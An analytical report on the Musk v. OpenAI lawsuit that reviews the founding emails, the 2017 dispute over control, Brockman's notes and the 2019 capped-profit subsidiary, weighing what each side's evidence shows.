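# Musk v. OpenAI: what the lawsuit showed about OpenAI's founding and governance

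## The lawsuit, its documents and the founding promises of 2015–2016

*Musk v. Altman* was a lawsuit about whether OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had broken the promises on which it raised its first money as a charity. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, co-founded OpenAI in December 2015 and was one of its largest early donors. He sued two of his co-founders, Sam Altman, its chief executive since 2019, and Greg Brockman, its president, along with OpenAI's companies and Microsoft, an investor since 2019. Another co-founder, the researcher Ilya Sutskever, was not a defendant but wrote several of the emails that both sides relied on. Musk also owns a competitor, xAI, which joined the suit as a plaintiff. OpenAI has always said that the suit's real purpose was to help xAI.

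The charity at the centre of the case is OpenAI, Inc., which was renamed OpenAI Foundation in a 2025 restructuring. "The nonprofit" refers to this charity, not the business later formed under it. The nonprofit's founders wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's 2018 Charter describes as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

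Musk first sued in a California state court on 29 February 2024. He dropped that suit on 11 June, the day before a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss it, and sued again in federal court on 5 August. The final version of the federal complaint, from May 2025, contained 26 claims, ranging from breach of contract to racketeering. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed many of them and postponed others, mostly antitrust claims, to a second phase. Four claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman remained in January 2026: breach of charitable trust, fraud, constructive fraud (deception by someone who owes the victim a special duty) and unjust enrichment. A charitable trust is property that the recipient must by law use for the specific charitable purpose for which it was given. Jury selection began in Oakland on 27 April 2026, and the trial ended on 18 May with a finding that Musk had sued too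 late.

### Where the documents come from

Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's founding comes from documents that one side wanted the public or a jury to read. OpenAI released the first of these five days after the state suit, in a post built around Musk's emails (OpenAI, 2024). Metz and Ghaffary (2024), in *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans*, reported the post as a counterattack. On 13 December, while Musk was asking the court to block OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company, OpenAI (2024) released a longer set of emails and text messages under headings that argued its case. OpenAI chose the contents of both posts, and the December set is incomplete. Black bars cover part of a 2016 email from Musk about the rival laboratory DeepMind and several lines of a 2017 progress report from Sutskever, and the names of some third parties are missing.

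Musk's lawyers made their own selection of documents for his court filings, including a June 2015 email in which Altman described the planned laboratory. The Decoder reported the email as a glimpse of the period before the founding. By late 2024, the court papers also included emails about a 2017 power struggle, which ABC News covered in *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*.

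A much larger release came in January 2026 from discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over documents and give sworn testimony. Sources' *20 revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit* reported thousands of unsealed pages, including partial depositions of Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella and former OpenAI board members. Brockman's private electronic notes, which Musk's side calls a diary, came out at the same time. Swift's *Diary of OpenAI co-founder threatens trouble in looming US trial against Musk* (2026) described them as a major problem for the defence. Musk's lawyers had chosen the extracts, and OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) printed longer passages from the same notes and accused Musk of cherry-picking.

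Even the unsealed files are incomplete. When OpenAI (2025) asked the judge in October to decide the case without a trial, the public copy of its motion left most of the deposition testimony blank. One blank follows the words "Musk proposed", just before the sentence on the $1 billion that OpenAI announced at its launch.

The trial exhibits are the least one-sided set of documents, since each side could introduce evidence that hurt the other. Under the court's *Pretrial Order No 1 in Musk v. Altman* (2026), the lawyers had to publish every admitted exhibit by 3 p.m. each day, and The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) kept a running list. Testimony was harder to follow from outside the courtroom because, according to the court's notice *Musk v. Altman trial* (2026), live audio started only on 4 May, after Musk had left the stand.

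Many accounts of the founding also rely on the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), dated 15 January. The order contains no trial findings. Summary judgment is a ruling without trial, available only if no important fact is in real dispute, and the judge must read the evidence in favour of the side opposing it, which was Musk. Gonzalez Rogers explained in a footnote that the parties accepted that the cited facts existed but might disagree about their "import or framing".

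The judge's order is good evidence that a document exists but much weaker evidence of what the document proves. She wrote that the founders "agreed" that safety should be a first requirement and that a foundation should own the technology, but the exhibit supporting this is an exchange between Altman and Musk alone, six months before OpenAI existed. She also quoted the founding certificate's commitment to open source but left out its last two words, "when applicable", which OpenAI had quoted in its motion.

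### From the first email to the certificate

The documents begin on 25 May 2015 with a message to Musk from Altman, who was then running Y Combinator (YC), a firm that funds and trains start-ups. Altman wrote that he had concluded that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, so it seemed good for "someone other than Google" to develop it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at YC, with the technology belonging to the world "via some sort of nonprofit" and the staff earning start-up-like pay if the project worked. Musk replied that the idea was probably worth a conversation.

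Altman sent Musk a fuller plan on 24 June. The laboratory would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", and safety would be "a first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Where it was unclear what that meant, a group of five would decide. Altman proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Researchers would get equity in YC's start-ups, so that their wealth would not depend on what they built. Altman also expected "an ongoing conversation" about which work to open-source, so even in this first plan openness would be decided case by case. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

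By October, Altman and Musk were discussing money and control together. In an exchange summarised by The Verge, Altman asked Musk for a large financial commitment and proposed a "Safety Board" that would hold a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. He and Musk would be its first two members, and up to three more would join over the next year. Musk wanted to settle governance first because he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction.

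On 20 November, the second key became a more ordinary legal device. Altman now planned a Delaware nonprofit called YC AI, whose board would consist of himself, Musk, Sutskever and two outsiders elected by a majority of the board. The bylaws would require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise "the safety of humanity", and the researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule. In his reply, Musk criticised the structure but not the safety clause. He wrote that the laboratory should be independent of YC and that paying people a nonprofit salary plus YC stock muddied their incentives. He thought it was "probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit". A C corp is an ordinary American company with shareholders.

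OpenAI has emphasized that sentence, heading this part of its December 2024 post with the statement that OpenAI began as a nonprofit, "which Elon questioned". But in the same month that he wrote it, Musk also proposed an "independent, pure play 501c3", meaning a tax-exempt charity, in which any surplus revenue would go into cash reserves. In that proposal, another exhibit on The Verge's list, he suggested the name Freemind, to convey digital intelligence "freely available to all". The list gives no exact day for the exhibit, but in it Musk mentions a call with Brockman, and Brockman wrote to Musk after a call on 22 November. If it was the same call, Musk proposed the charity after the C corp. In that case, the earlier email shows that he had considered a company but is little evidence of what he finally agreed to fund.

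Musk and Altman drafted the launch announcement on 8 December. Musk's version described a nonprofit research company working for humanity as a whole, "unencumbered by an obligation to generate financial returns". It would aim to spread AI technology as broadly as possible, so that its power was "not overly concentrated". Altman's redraft kept both ideas, and the published text stayed close to Musk's original. Musk told Altman that the whole point of the release was to attract top talent, which matters when reading it for binding terms. OpenAI launched publicly on 11 December with Musk and Altman as co-chairs.

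The certificate of incorporation, filed in Delaware that same week, is the only one of these founding texts with legal force of its own. Its stated purpose for the nonprofit was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology. The results were meant to benefit everyone, and the nonprofit would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". It was not to operate for anyone's private gain. "Seek to" and "when applicable" both weaken the open-source commitment, and nobody defined when it would apply. The Verge lists the 2015 certificate but quotes language about AGI benefiting all of humanity that, according to OpenAI, was added only by an amendment in April 2020.

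### What "open" meant in 2016

On 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, an outside correspondent emailed Musk to congratulate him on a rocket landing and to object to his interviews. The correspondent argued that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might make the world more dangerous, and linked to an essay that made the case at length. Musk forwarded the email to his co-founders.

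Sutskever replied within the hour. He took the essay to be about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system goes from ordinary to overwhelming ability very quickly. He argued that if this happened and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware. It would therefore make sense for OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, "but it's totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was definitely right in the short term, and possibly the medium term, for recruitment. Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

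Musk later testified in his deposition that his gifts came with two fundamental terms, that OpenAI be open source and that it remain a nonprofit. The January exchange is hard to reconcile with the first term, because Musk accepted in writing, when he was just starting to give money, that the science could one day be closed. He did so again in March, after a *Wired* fact-checker asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. Brockman proposed to answer that this was the best approach for now but might not be later, for example with a dangerous technology, and Musk agreed that this sounded good.

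How much this damages Musk's position depends on the reason for secrecy. Sutskever and Brockman both cited danger, and neither mentioned protecting a product from competitors. The main text of OpenAI's March 2024 post quotes Sutskever up to "share the science" but omits the bracketed remark about sharing everything in the meantime. It presents the exchange as proof that Musk knew the mission "did not imply open-sourcing AGI". The emails support that, but they give less support to the broader idea that Musk had agreed to closed commercial models, which nobody raised in the exchange.

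Two other episodes from 2016 show what Musk thought he was funding. In September, Microsoft offered $60 million of computing for $10 million, on condition that OpenAI evaluate and "evangelize" Microsoft's products. Musk said the terms made him feel nauseous, and he approved the deal only after Microsoft dropped the promotional duties and let either side leave at any time. In December, worried about urgency, he told associates at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that DeepMind was moving very fast and that setting OpenAI up as a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move". So a year after OpenAI's founding, Musk had at least private doubts about the nonprofit status he would later sue over.

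### The billion dollars and what arrived

Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. On 22 November 2015 Musk told them that figure would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending, and that they should announce a $1 billion funding commitment. "This is real," he wrote, adding that he would cover whatever others did not provide. OpenAI then announced that its donors had "committed $1 billion".

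OpenAI's tax filings show that it received about $133.2 million in charitable contributions between 2016 and 2020, or 13 percent of the announced figure. Musk gave about $38 million of that, or about 29 percent. By these figures, he did not cover what others failed to give, but whether he broke a promise is arguable because his email set no date for doing so.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California divided Musk's $38 million into quarterly payments of $5 million during 2016 and 2017 and $12.7 million for office rent from September 2016 to September 2020. Subtracting the rent leaves roughly $25 million, or about five quarterly payments. The money reached OpenAI indirectly, first through a YC charity and then through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a sponsoring charity that legally owns the money and takes the donor's advice on where to send it. Musk's share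 of contributions was much larger early on. Brockman's notes from November 2017 record Musk complaining that he had not expected to provide 70 percent of the cash contributions.

Press reports often give $44 million or $45 million for Musk instead. The higher figure comes from a March 2024 post in which OpenAI said the nonprofit had raised "less than $45M from Elon and more than $90M from other donors". Both limits are consistent with Musk contributing $38 million of the $133.2 million total, which leaves about $95 million from everyone else. The $44 million figure appeared in coverage of Musk's request for an injunction in late 2024. OpenAI's post has no breakdown that would explain the roughly $6 million difference between that figure and $38 million, and the disputed noncash gifts, four Tesla cars that went to OpenAI employees, were worth far too little to account for it. The $38 million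 figure is safer because the judge took it from payment records and treated it as undisputed.

### How each side read the promises

No signed contract sets out what Musk was to get for his money. The judge dismissed his claim for breach of an express contract, and in October 2025 Musk dropped his claim that the founders' conduct had created an implied one. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that no smoking-gun document had appeared two weeks into the trial. Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026) describes closing arguments that were largely about whom to believe. Musk's lawyer told the jurors that OpenAI could not win unless they trusted Altman, and OpenAI's lawyer answered that no document or other witness backed Musk up.

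Musk argues that he funded OpenAI on the understanding that it would stay a nonprofit charity. The certificate, the announcement and his own "pure play 501c3" email are all consistent with this. OpenAI replied that he had made ordinary gifts for general purposes, and that he had never objected to its tax filings and audited accounts, which he had access to and which reported no restricted donations. It added that any "restrictions" his lawyers could name were just its own public statements of purpose, which bind every charity regardless of who donates. The judge considered the question open enough to go to trial. The purpose clause does not mention subsidiaries, so it neither allows nor forbids the for-profit company that OpenAI later built.

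The argument over openness has the most direct evidence, which favours OpenAI on the narrow question of whether the founders' promise was unconditional. Musk can show that they promised to seek open source and to spread the technology widely, but the words "when applicable" in the certificate and his own replies to Sutskever and Brockman make it hard to show that the promise had no conditions.

Safety got much less attention in court, although it was the founders' stated reason for starting OpenAI. Musk's original complaint was that OpenAI had put profit ahead of safety. OpenAI answers that its mission is still AGI that benefits everyone. When Musk's lawyer asked what the AI researcher Stuart Russell could discuss as a witness, Gonzalez Rogers ruled that existential risk was outside the scope of the trial. The jury therefore had little reason to consider what had happened to the Safety Board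 or the consent rule that Altman promised for the bylaws.

Both Musk and OpenAI appeal to the founding promise of shared control. The 2015 plans all left decisions about dangerous technology to a group, and in April 2016 Musk said the founders had created OpenAI so that no one company or person would control AI's power. He argues that OpenAI betrayed this promise by tying itself to Microsoft. OpenAI says it turned Musk down on the same principle in September 2017, when he wanted majority equity and sole initial control of a new for-profit company.

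## The 2017–2018 dispute over control and Musk's departure

Musk had privately wondered since December 2016 whether the nonprofit was a mistake. His co-founders came to share that doubt in the summer of 2017 because of the cost of computing. On 12 July, Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman a memo titled "The business of building AGI". He argued that breakthroughs in AI had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train. In longer experiments, researchers could not keep everything in their heads and improve on it, so a laboratory's hardware limited what it could discover. Engineers had also recently learned to spread one experiment across hundreds of GPUs, the main chips used to train AI, so a company with more chips could now run bigger experiments, not just more of them.

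OpenAI had 600 GPUs, while Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI groups, had about 100,000. He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the next year. Spending would then have to grow exponentially, although he thought AGI would take less than $10 billion of hardware in total. Musk's gifts of $5 million a quarter would have covered the first year. But $10 billion was ten times the $1 billion OpenAI had announced at its launch, and donors had delivered only a small part of that $1 billion.

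The day after the memo, Brockman described a conversation with Musk to Shivon Zilis, an OpenAI adviser who became Musk's go-between with the other founders. According to Brockman, Musk said the nonprofit was definitely the right structure early on but "may not be the right one now", and Brockman and Sutskever agreed. A week later Musk forwarded a news article about China's AI plans, calling it "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman replied with a timetable in which OpenAI would be a nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit research and hardware company from 2018, and eventually a government project.

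### Equity and board seats

Agreeing on who would run the company was much harder. On 28 August, Zilis sent Musk a list of Brockman and Sutskever's concerns. They would accept Musk having near-total control at first if he put in enough hours, but they wanted an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. They also wanted power to be shared after two or three years. Brockman leaned towards an equal split of the equity, while Zilis thought that he and Sutskever would each accept slightly more than a tenth of Musk's stake. Musk replied within minutes that this was very annoying and that Zilis should encourage them to go and start a company.

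The talks continued anyway. On 4 September, Brockman told Zilis that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50–60 percent of the equity. The plan at that point gave Musk three board seats or a quarter of the board, whichever was larger.

On 13 September, Musk asked for a fourth board seat. Sutskever, Brockman and Altman would hold three seats elected by the ordinary shareholders, and the first round of investors, in which Musk would have a supermajority, would appoint "four (not three)". An even split would have let Musk block his co-founders but not overrule them, whereas four of seven seats gave him a majority. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but he expected this to change quickly as the board grew to 12 or, more likely, 16 members. On a board of 16, his four seats would carry 25 percent of the votes, which he called his minimum comfort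 level. The four founders together would have seven of the 16 votes.

Under his own rules, however, Musk's control would have shrunk only if he allowed it. Every new director would have needed the approval of all but one of the existing directors, or six votes on a board of seven. Musk's four appointees could therefore have blocked any new director and kept the board at seven indefinitely.

Altman's testimony suggests that the founders saw this problem. He told the jury that Musk claimed to want control only in the early days but would not sign a contract that said so, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Altman also recalled that when the co-founders asked what would happen to that control if Musk died, Musk said maybe he should pass it to his children. OpenAI had made a similar claim in January 2026 and had also said that Musk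 wanted majority equity partly to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars, but it quoted no document from 2017 to support either claim.

Brockman's testimony has better support. According to Wang's *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026), he recalled that Musk seemed open to having Altman as chief executive but then decided that "people needed to know he was in charge". Brockman and Sutskever had described the same demand in an email to Musk at the time. Brockman also testified that Musk stormed around a table after learning he would not get control, and that Brockman thought Musk was going to hit him. Bloomberg Law's *Brockman Says Musk's Lack of AI Knowledge Was Concern at OpenAI* (2026) reported that Musk's co-founders doubted he had the patience to run the company and complained that he had called a predecessor of ChatGPT "stupid".

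These negotiations weaken Musk's claim that he always wanted OpenAI to stay a charity. In its January 2026 order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that Musk had insisted throughout on a "philanthropic endeavor", a phrase from notes of a September 2017 call. OpenAI has published a longer extract from those notes, in which Musk asks how to move from a nonprofit to something "essentially philanthropic" that is also a "B-corp or C-corp or something". By B-corp the founders meant roughly a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Musk added that the nonprofit should still exist "in some form", and he agreed when Sutskever suggested making the new company "beholden to the mission". According to OpenAI, Musk created a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial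 Intelligence Technologies, Inc. that same month.

Musk had accepted a for-profit company in principle, provided it served the mission and he controlled it at the start. At the trial he said he could have founded OpenAI as a business and "deliberately chose" not to. That fairly describes 2015, but by September 2017 he was negotiating his share of a for-profit company.

### The "Honest Thoughts" email

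On 19 September, Brockman and Sutskever were close to making a final commitment, which included a promise not to recruit OpenAI's staff if they left. Instead, the next day they sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that they had kept quiet about several concerns because they feared damaging the relationship or losing both men as partners.

Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that they wanted to work with him so much that they would give up equity and personal control and make themselves easy to fire. But they said they had been careless about what control would mean for the world if they succeeded. The proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said that he did not want this, but the negotiation had shown them how much control mattered to him. He had insisted on being chief executive while also saying that he hated the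 job. They also rejected his argument that their ability to leave was their greatest power, because a company on track to AGI would matter more than any individual in it. They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an AGI dictatorship, and thought it would be a bad idea to build a structure that let Musk become a dictator instead. They were less worried about Tesla buying Cerebras, a chip start-up that OpenAI hoped to merge with, but noted that Tesla had a duty to maximise returns for its own shareholders.

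The section addressed to Altman was shorter and in some ways harsher. Brockman and Sutskever admired his judgment and credited him with holding firm on long-term control when they had not. But they wrote that they had not been able to fully trust him because they did not understand what he was trying to achieve, and that his reasons for wanting the title of chief executive kept changing. They asked whether AGI was really his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals.

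They also criticised themselves for letting the prospect of financial returns in two or three years drive their decisions, and for failing to push on control because they thought their equity was good enough. They admitted they had not spoken their "full truth" during the negotiation.

Musk answered nine minutes later. He told them to do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding it until they made "a firm commitment to stay". Otherwise, he wrote, he was a fool giving them "free funding" for a start-up. Within the hour he added that this was not an ultimatum to accept the earlier terms, which were no longer on offer. He repeated the phrase "free funding" in court nearly nine years later, when he testified that his $38 million had been "essentially free funding" for an $800 billion company (quoted in Legum, 2026, *The humiliating cross-examination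 of Elon Musk*).

The email became public in late 2024. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* emphasised that Altman's co-founders had serious concerns about him as early as 2017. Two days after the email, Zilis had told Musk that Altman had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever, found them childish at times, and wanted ten days away to think. Some readers on an online forum popular with AI safety researchers were more critical of this reaction, and one argued that the pair had raised legitimate concerns and that Altman had cast himself as the injured party. That may be right, but the evidence is a summary by Zilis, who was reporting to Musk. The email is at least as damaging to Musk, since it is the best contemporary evidence that his demand for control ended the deal.

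At trial, Musk's lawyers again questioned Altman's trustworthiness. They cross-examined him using testimony from Sutskever and other former colleagues, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

### What the founders assured Musk

Altman gave Musk the clearest written assurance of the period on the morning of 21 September, when he replied, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" The next day, Zilis told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever "would like to continue with the non-profit structure" and knew they would have to guarantee not to go off and do something else. She later added that Altman was happy to keep the nonprofit and continue supporting it.

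The first of Zilis's messages was an email she wrote to Musk, and the words are her summary. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrongly described it as an assurance that Brockman gave Musk through an email to her. The order also wrongly calls her an OpenAI board member at the time. In March 2018 she was still discussing with Musk whether to join the board, and recommended against it for the moment. She testified that she served from 2020 to 2023.

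Zilis's role affects both sides' arguments. Brockman and Sutskever could expect her to tell Musk what they said, so it is reasonable to treat her message as a second-hand assurance to him. But she probably also told him that they had not given up on a for-profit company. OpenAI says that in October they asked her whether a B-corp with Musk was still possible, and she answered that Musk thought it could be, but not for another six to nine months.

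None of these messages contained a promise never to create a company. Under cross-examination by OpenAI's lawyer, Zilis conceded that she knew of no promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit or to avoid a for-profit subsidiary, Wang reported. She described the end of the talks as a "weird halfway breakup", in which the other three accepted the existing nonprofit but remained interested in a company that could attract investors.

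It was also uncertain whether donations could pay for the work. Altman told Zilis that he saw a definite path to tens of millions of dollars and mentioned a possible $100 million from someone called Holden, presumably Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, according to Transformer. Karnofsky, then on OpenAI's board, was annoyed by the for-profit plan and had not firmly committed any money. Even $100 million would have been one percent of Sutskever's upper estimate for hardware.

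### Brockman's notes

Musk's best evidence that the assurances were insincere comes from private notes Brockman wrote on 6 November 2017, about six weeks later. After breakfast with Sutskever, Brockman recorded their conclusion that "we truly want the b-corp". He wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they were "doing b-corp" three months later, "then it was a lie". He also wrote of Musk that "the true answer is that we want him out". After a meeting with Musk, he added that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to "steal the non-profit from him" by converting it without him.

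Musk's lawyers presented these lines as a confession. "Stole a charity" became their description of the whole case.

OpenAI replied that "committed" referred to a specific offer. By its account, Zilis had said in early October that Musk wanted two more board seats, a promise from Brockman and Sutskever not to quit for some time, and an agreement not to recruit staff after leaving. Brockman and Sutskever never accepted the offer. On this reading, Brockman was refusing to make a promise he might break.

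The surrounding notes largely support OpenAI on this point. Directly after the line about a lie, Brockman drafted what they would tell Musk instead, which was that they had concerns and wanted to see how fundraising went. He later recorded telling Musk that they wanted to get more results and raise money in the nonprofit. Musk had demanded a commitment "to stay" in his email of 20 September, and Zilis confirmed in court that Brockman and Sutskever never agreed to stay for two years. The full remark about stealing the nonprofit also gives a reason not to do it.

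OpenAI's explanation fits another line from the same day less well. Brockman wrote that he could not see them becoming a for-profit without "a very nasty fight", and predicted that Musk would be able to say, "correctly", that they "weren't honest with him in the end", since they still hoped for a for-profit, "just without him". OpenAI argues that its founders never hid their preference for a B-corp and that Brockman was worried about accepting Musk's terms and then breaking them. But Brockman does not mention accepting any terms in that sentence. And even if Musk knew that they wanted a company, that is different from knowing that they wanted one without him. OpenAI itself says that they "privately considered" removing him from the board.

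Nobody removed Musk. In the longer extract, Altman says he would like Musk to stay on the board and "not go to war", and Brockman notes Sutskever's view that they "morally should not be kicking elon out". This counts against the Tom's Hardware headline *OpenAI cofounder's journal seemingly outlines plot with Altman to oust Musk*. Altman's remarks are still awkward for him, because his enthusiasm for the nonprofit in September evidently depended a good deal on what Brockman and Sutskever wanted. He told them that if they would not be happy with the nonprofit, "let's figure out the b-corp".

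Tom's Hardware also reported that OpenAI had left some extracts unanswered. This is true of an entry from September, but not of the "nasty fight" passage, which OpenAI printed. In the September entry, Brockman wrote that this was their only chance to "get out from Elon", and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He thought Musk's terms would ruin both their ability to choose and "the economics". OpenAI also did not address an entry from later in November headed "our plan", in which Brockman wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions" and that maybe they should "flip to a for profit".

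Musk's lawyers used the September entry heavily at trial. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that Brockman disclosed a stake worth almost $30 billion, and that one of the lawyers then asked why he had not donated most of it to the nonprofit. Brockman testified that the mission had always come first and that the notes expressed frustration, not a concrete plan. The heading "our plan" makes it hard to accept that description of every entry. But Brockman and Sutskever had told Musk in "Honest Thoughts" that money was influencing their decisions, so Musk knew about the motive, if not the amount.

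Brockman also denied ever committing to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit (Yuan, 2026, *Personal diary of OpenAI’s Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit*). The written record is consistent with that denial but fits less well with the broader claim in OpenAI's reply that "no one ever lied to Elon", because Brockman expected Musk to have a fair complaint about honesty if they went ahead without him.

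### The coin offering and Tesla

In early November, Musk told the others that nobody would give a nonprofit the money they needed and that donors who saw the $10 billion figure would "run to the hills", but he encouraged them to try. Over the winter they considered raising $10 billion through an initial coin offering (ICO), a public sale of newly created cryptocurrency tokens. The plan would have involved a for-profit subsidiary.

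OpenAI says Musk agreed to the ICO in mid-January 2018 and said that OpenAI had solved its long-term funding problem. The emails from that month are less clear. On 21 January, Altman warned Musk that members of the safety team had many concerns about the ICO and said he wanted to consult the whole staff in confidence. Musk replied "Absolutely", which could mean only that he approved of consulting them. Ten days later, he wrote that he had considered the ICO and would not support it because OpenAI would lose its credibility.

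In the same message, Musk wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He saw two possible remedies. OpenAI could expand greatly, with far more donated money and a stronger board, or Tesla could greatly expand its AI work. If nothing changed, he would reduce his involvement to almost nothing.

In his reply that evening, Brockman gave Musk the last important assurance before Musk left. He wrote that OpenAI's biggest tool was "the moral high ground", and that to keep it they must try their best "to remain a non-profit". The judge quoted this pledge in her order, though not an earlier part of the email in which Brockman reported an appetite for donations but a "very large appetite for investments". He also told Musk that Altman was working on a new fundraising structure, which the judge did mention. The whole email gave a reader good reason to expect OpenAI to take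 investors' money in some form.

Musk preferred to fund OpenAI through Tesla. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher he had recruited from OpenAI to Tesla, had written to him that OpenAI was burning cash and could not compete with Google on its current funding. Karpathy thought that a for-profit OpenAI might attract investors, but that building a product would distract from research and investors might push it in the wrong direction. His "most promising option" was to attach OpenAI to Tesla "as its cash cow". OpenAI would help Tesla achieve full self-driving, and the extra revenue would pay for AI research. Musk forwarded this to Sutskever and Brockman on 1 February, commenting that Karpathy was "exactly right". Musk thought that even with Tesla the chance of counterbalancing Google was small, but "it just isn't zero".

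The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California attributed the "cash cow" phrase to Musk and placed it in the 2017 negotiations. The phrase was Karpathy's and dates from January 2018, although Musk endorsed it. OpenAI says Musk had been pressing for a merger with Tesla since autumn 2017. That proposal is difficult to reconcile with Musk's case because it would have tied a charity's research to a listed company in which he was the largest shareholder. In his testimony, Altman cited it as evidence that Musk wanted both profit and control.

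### Resignation

Musk left the board in February 2018, citing a conflict with Tesla's own AI work. The conflict was real. According to Wang, OpenAI's lawyer questioned Zilis about emails in which Musk considered poaching several OpenAI employees for Tesla. But Musk's January messages show that he had also lost confidence in OpenAI and was unhappy with its management. Brockman testified that Musk "gave up". The judge dated the resignation to 20 February, but on 25 March Zilis reminded Musk that he was "technically on the board" and needed to send Altman a note resigning as of that date.

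OpenAI says that Musk supported its search for billions of dollars as he was leaving and gave it a "0%" chance without the money. That figure comes from an email he sent in December 2018, ten months after he left. After three days of Musk's testimony, Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Trial Against OpenAI Hits Some Rough Spots in First Week* (2026) concluded that the complicated history had cast some doubt on his simple story of betrayal.

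Musk kept some ties to OpenAI. When Zilis asked whether she should stay "close and friendly" with the other founders to keep information flowing, he said she should. He also agreed to keep donating, and paid just under $10 million towards OpenAI's office rent after he resigned.

The timing of Musk's gifts limits how much money the assurances could have led him to give. About $28 million of his $38 million had arrived by the time he resigned. Most of that probably came before Altman's message of 21 September, since OpenAI writes that by November the founders were hoping Musk would "resume funding". The assurances could have influenced the later rent payments, about a quarter of his total, but by then Musk had also read Brockman's email about investors.

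## How the for-profit company was built and restructured, 2018–2025

In March 2018, within weeks of Musk's departure, Altman shared plans with Microsoft for a commercial venture selling AI training hardware and related services. Nadella circulated them to colleagues. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about the plans. He doubted that they had funded an open effort to gather machine-learning talent so that OpenAI could build a "closed, for profit thing on its back".

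The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted this email in its January 2026 order. Scott was reacting to a hardware business, not the company that OpenAI announced a year later, so the email is weak evidence of his view of that company's design. But it shows that a senior executive at OpenAI's future main investor immediately saw a possible conflict with the donors.

### The capped-profit company of 2019

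OpenAI (2019) announced its for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, on 11 March 2019. It said it would need to spend billions of dollars on computing and staff, and that no existing legal structure let it raise that much while serving its mission. Its need for outside money is hard to dispute, since Microsoft's first investment, $1 billion in July 2019, was more than seven times what donors gave the nonprofit between 2016 and 2020.

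OpenAI LP was a limited partnership. The nonprofit ran it as general partner, and investors and employees held financial stakes as limited partners. The limited partners all signed agreements accepting that the company's duty to the OpenAI Charter came first, even if they lost their entire stake. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes in it at any one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the limited partners' interests might conflict with the mission, including decisions about paying investors and employees.

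OpenAI also capped investors' returns. The cap for the first round was 100 times the investment, so a $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion. Any returns above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower caps in later rounds, and predicted that if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed investors and staff.

The announcement gave no total for these caps. In a deposition, OpenAI's corporate representative put the total "north of $250 billion", which the company had to reach before the nonprofit shared in the residual returns. That is at least 25 times what Sutskever had thought the hardware for AGI would cost. Musk's lawyers called the cap illusory. It would have limited investors' returns if OpenAI's prediction about orders of magnitude came true, but the nonprofit would have received nothing from any ordinary commercial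 success.

The same witness testified that OpenAI moved all its employees and "substantially all" of the intellectual property developed at the nonprofit into the company. OpenAI had said publicly that the new company employed "most of our staff", then around 100 people, and would continue the nonprofit's research, but it did not mention the intellectual property. The nonprofit still had authority over what it had transferred, because it controlled the company, but it no longer had its own laboratory. It kept some educational and policy programmes, its control of the board and its claim to returns above the caps, so the later disputes over the structure were about almost everything it had left.

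### What Microsoft received

Microsoft's three main investments came with these limits:

| Date | Invested | Maximum return | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 times |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 times |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion at first | 6 times |

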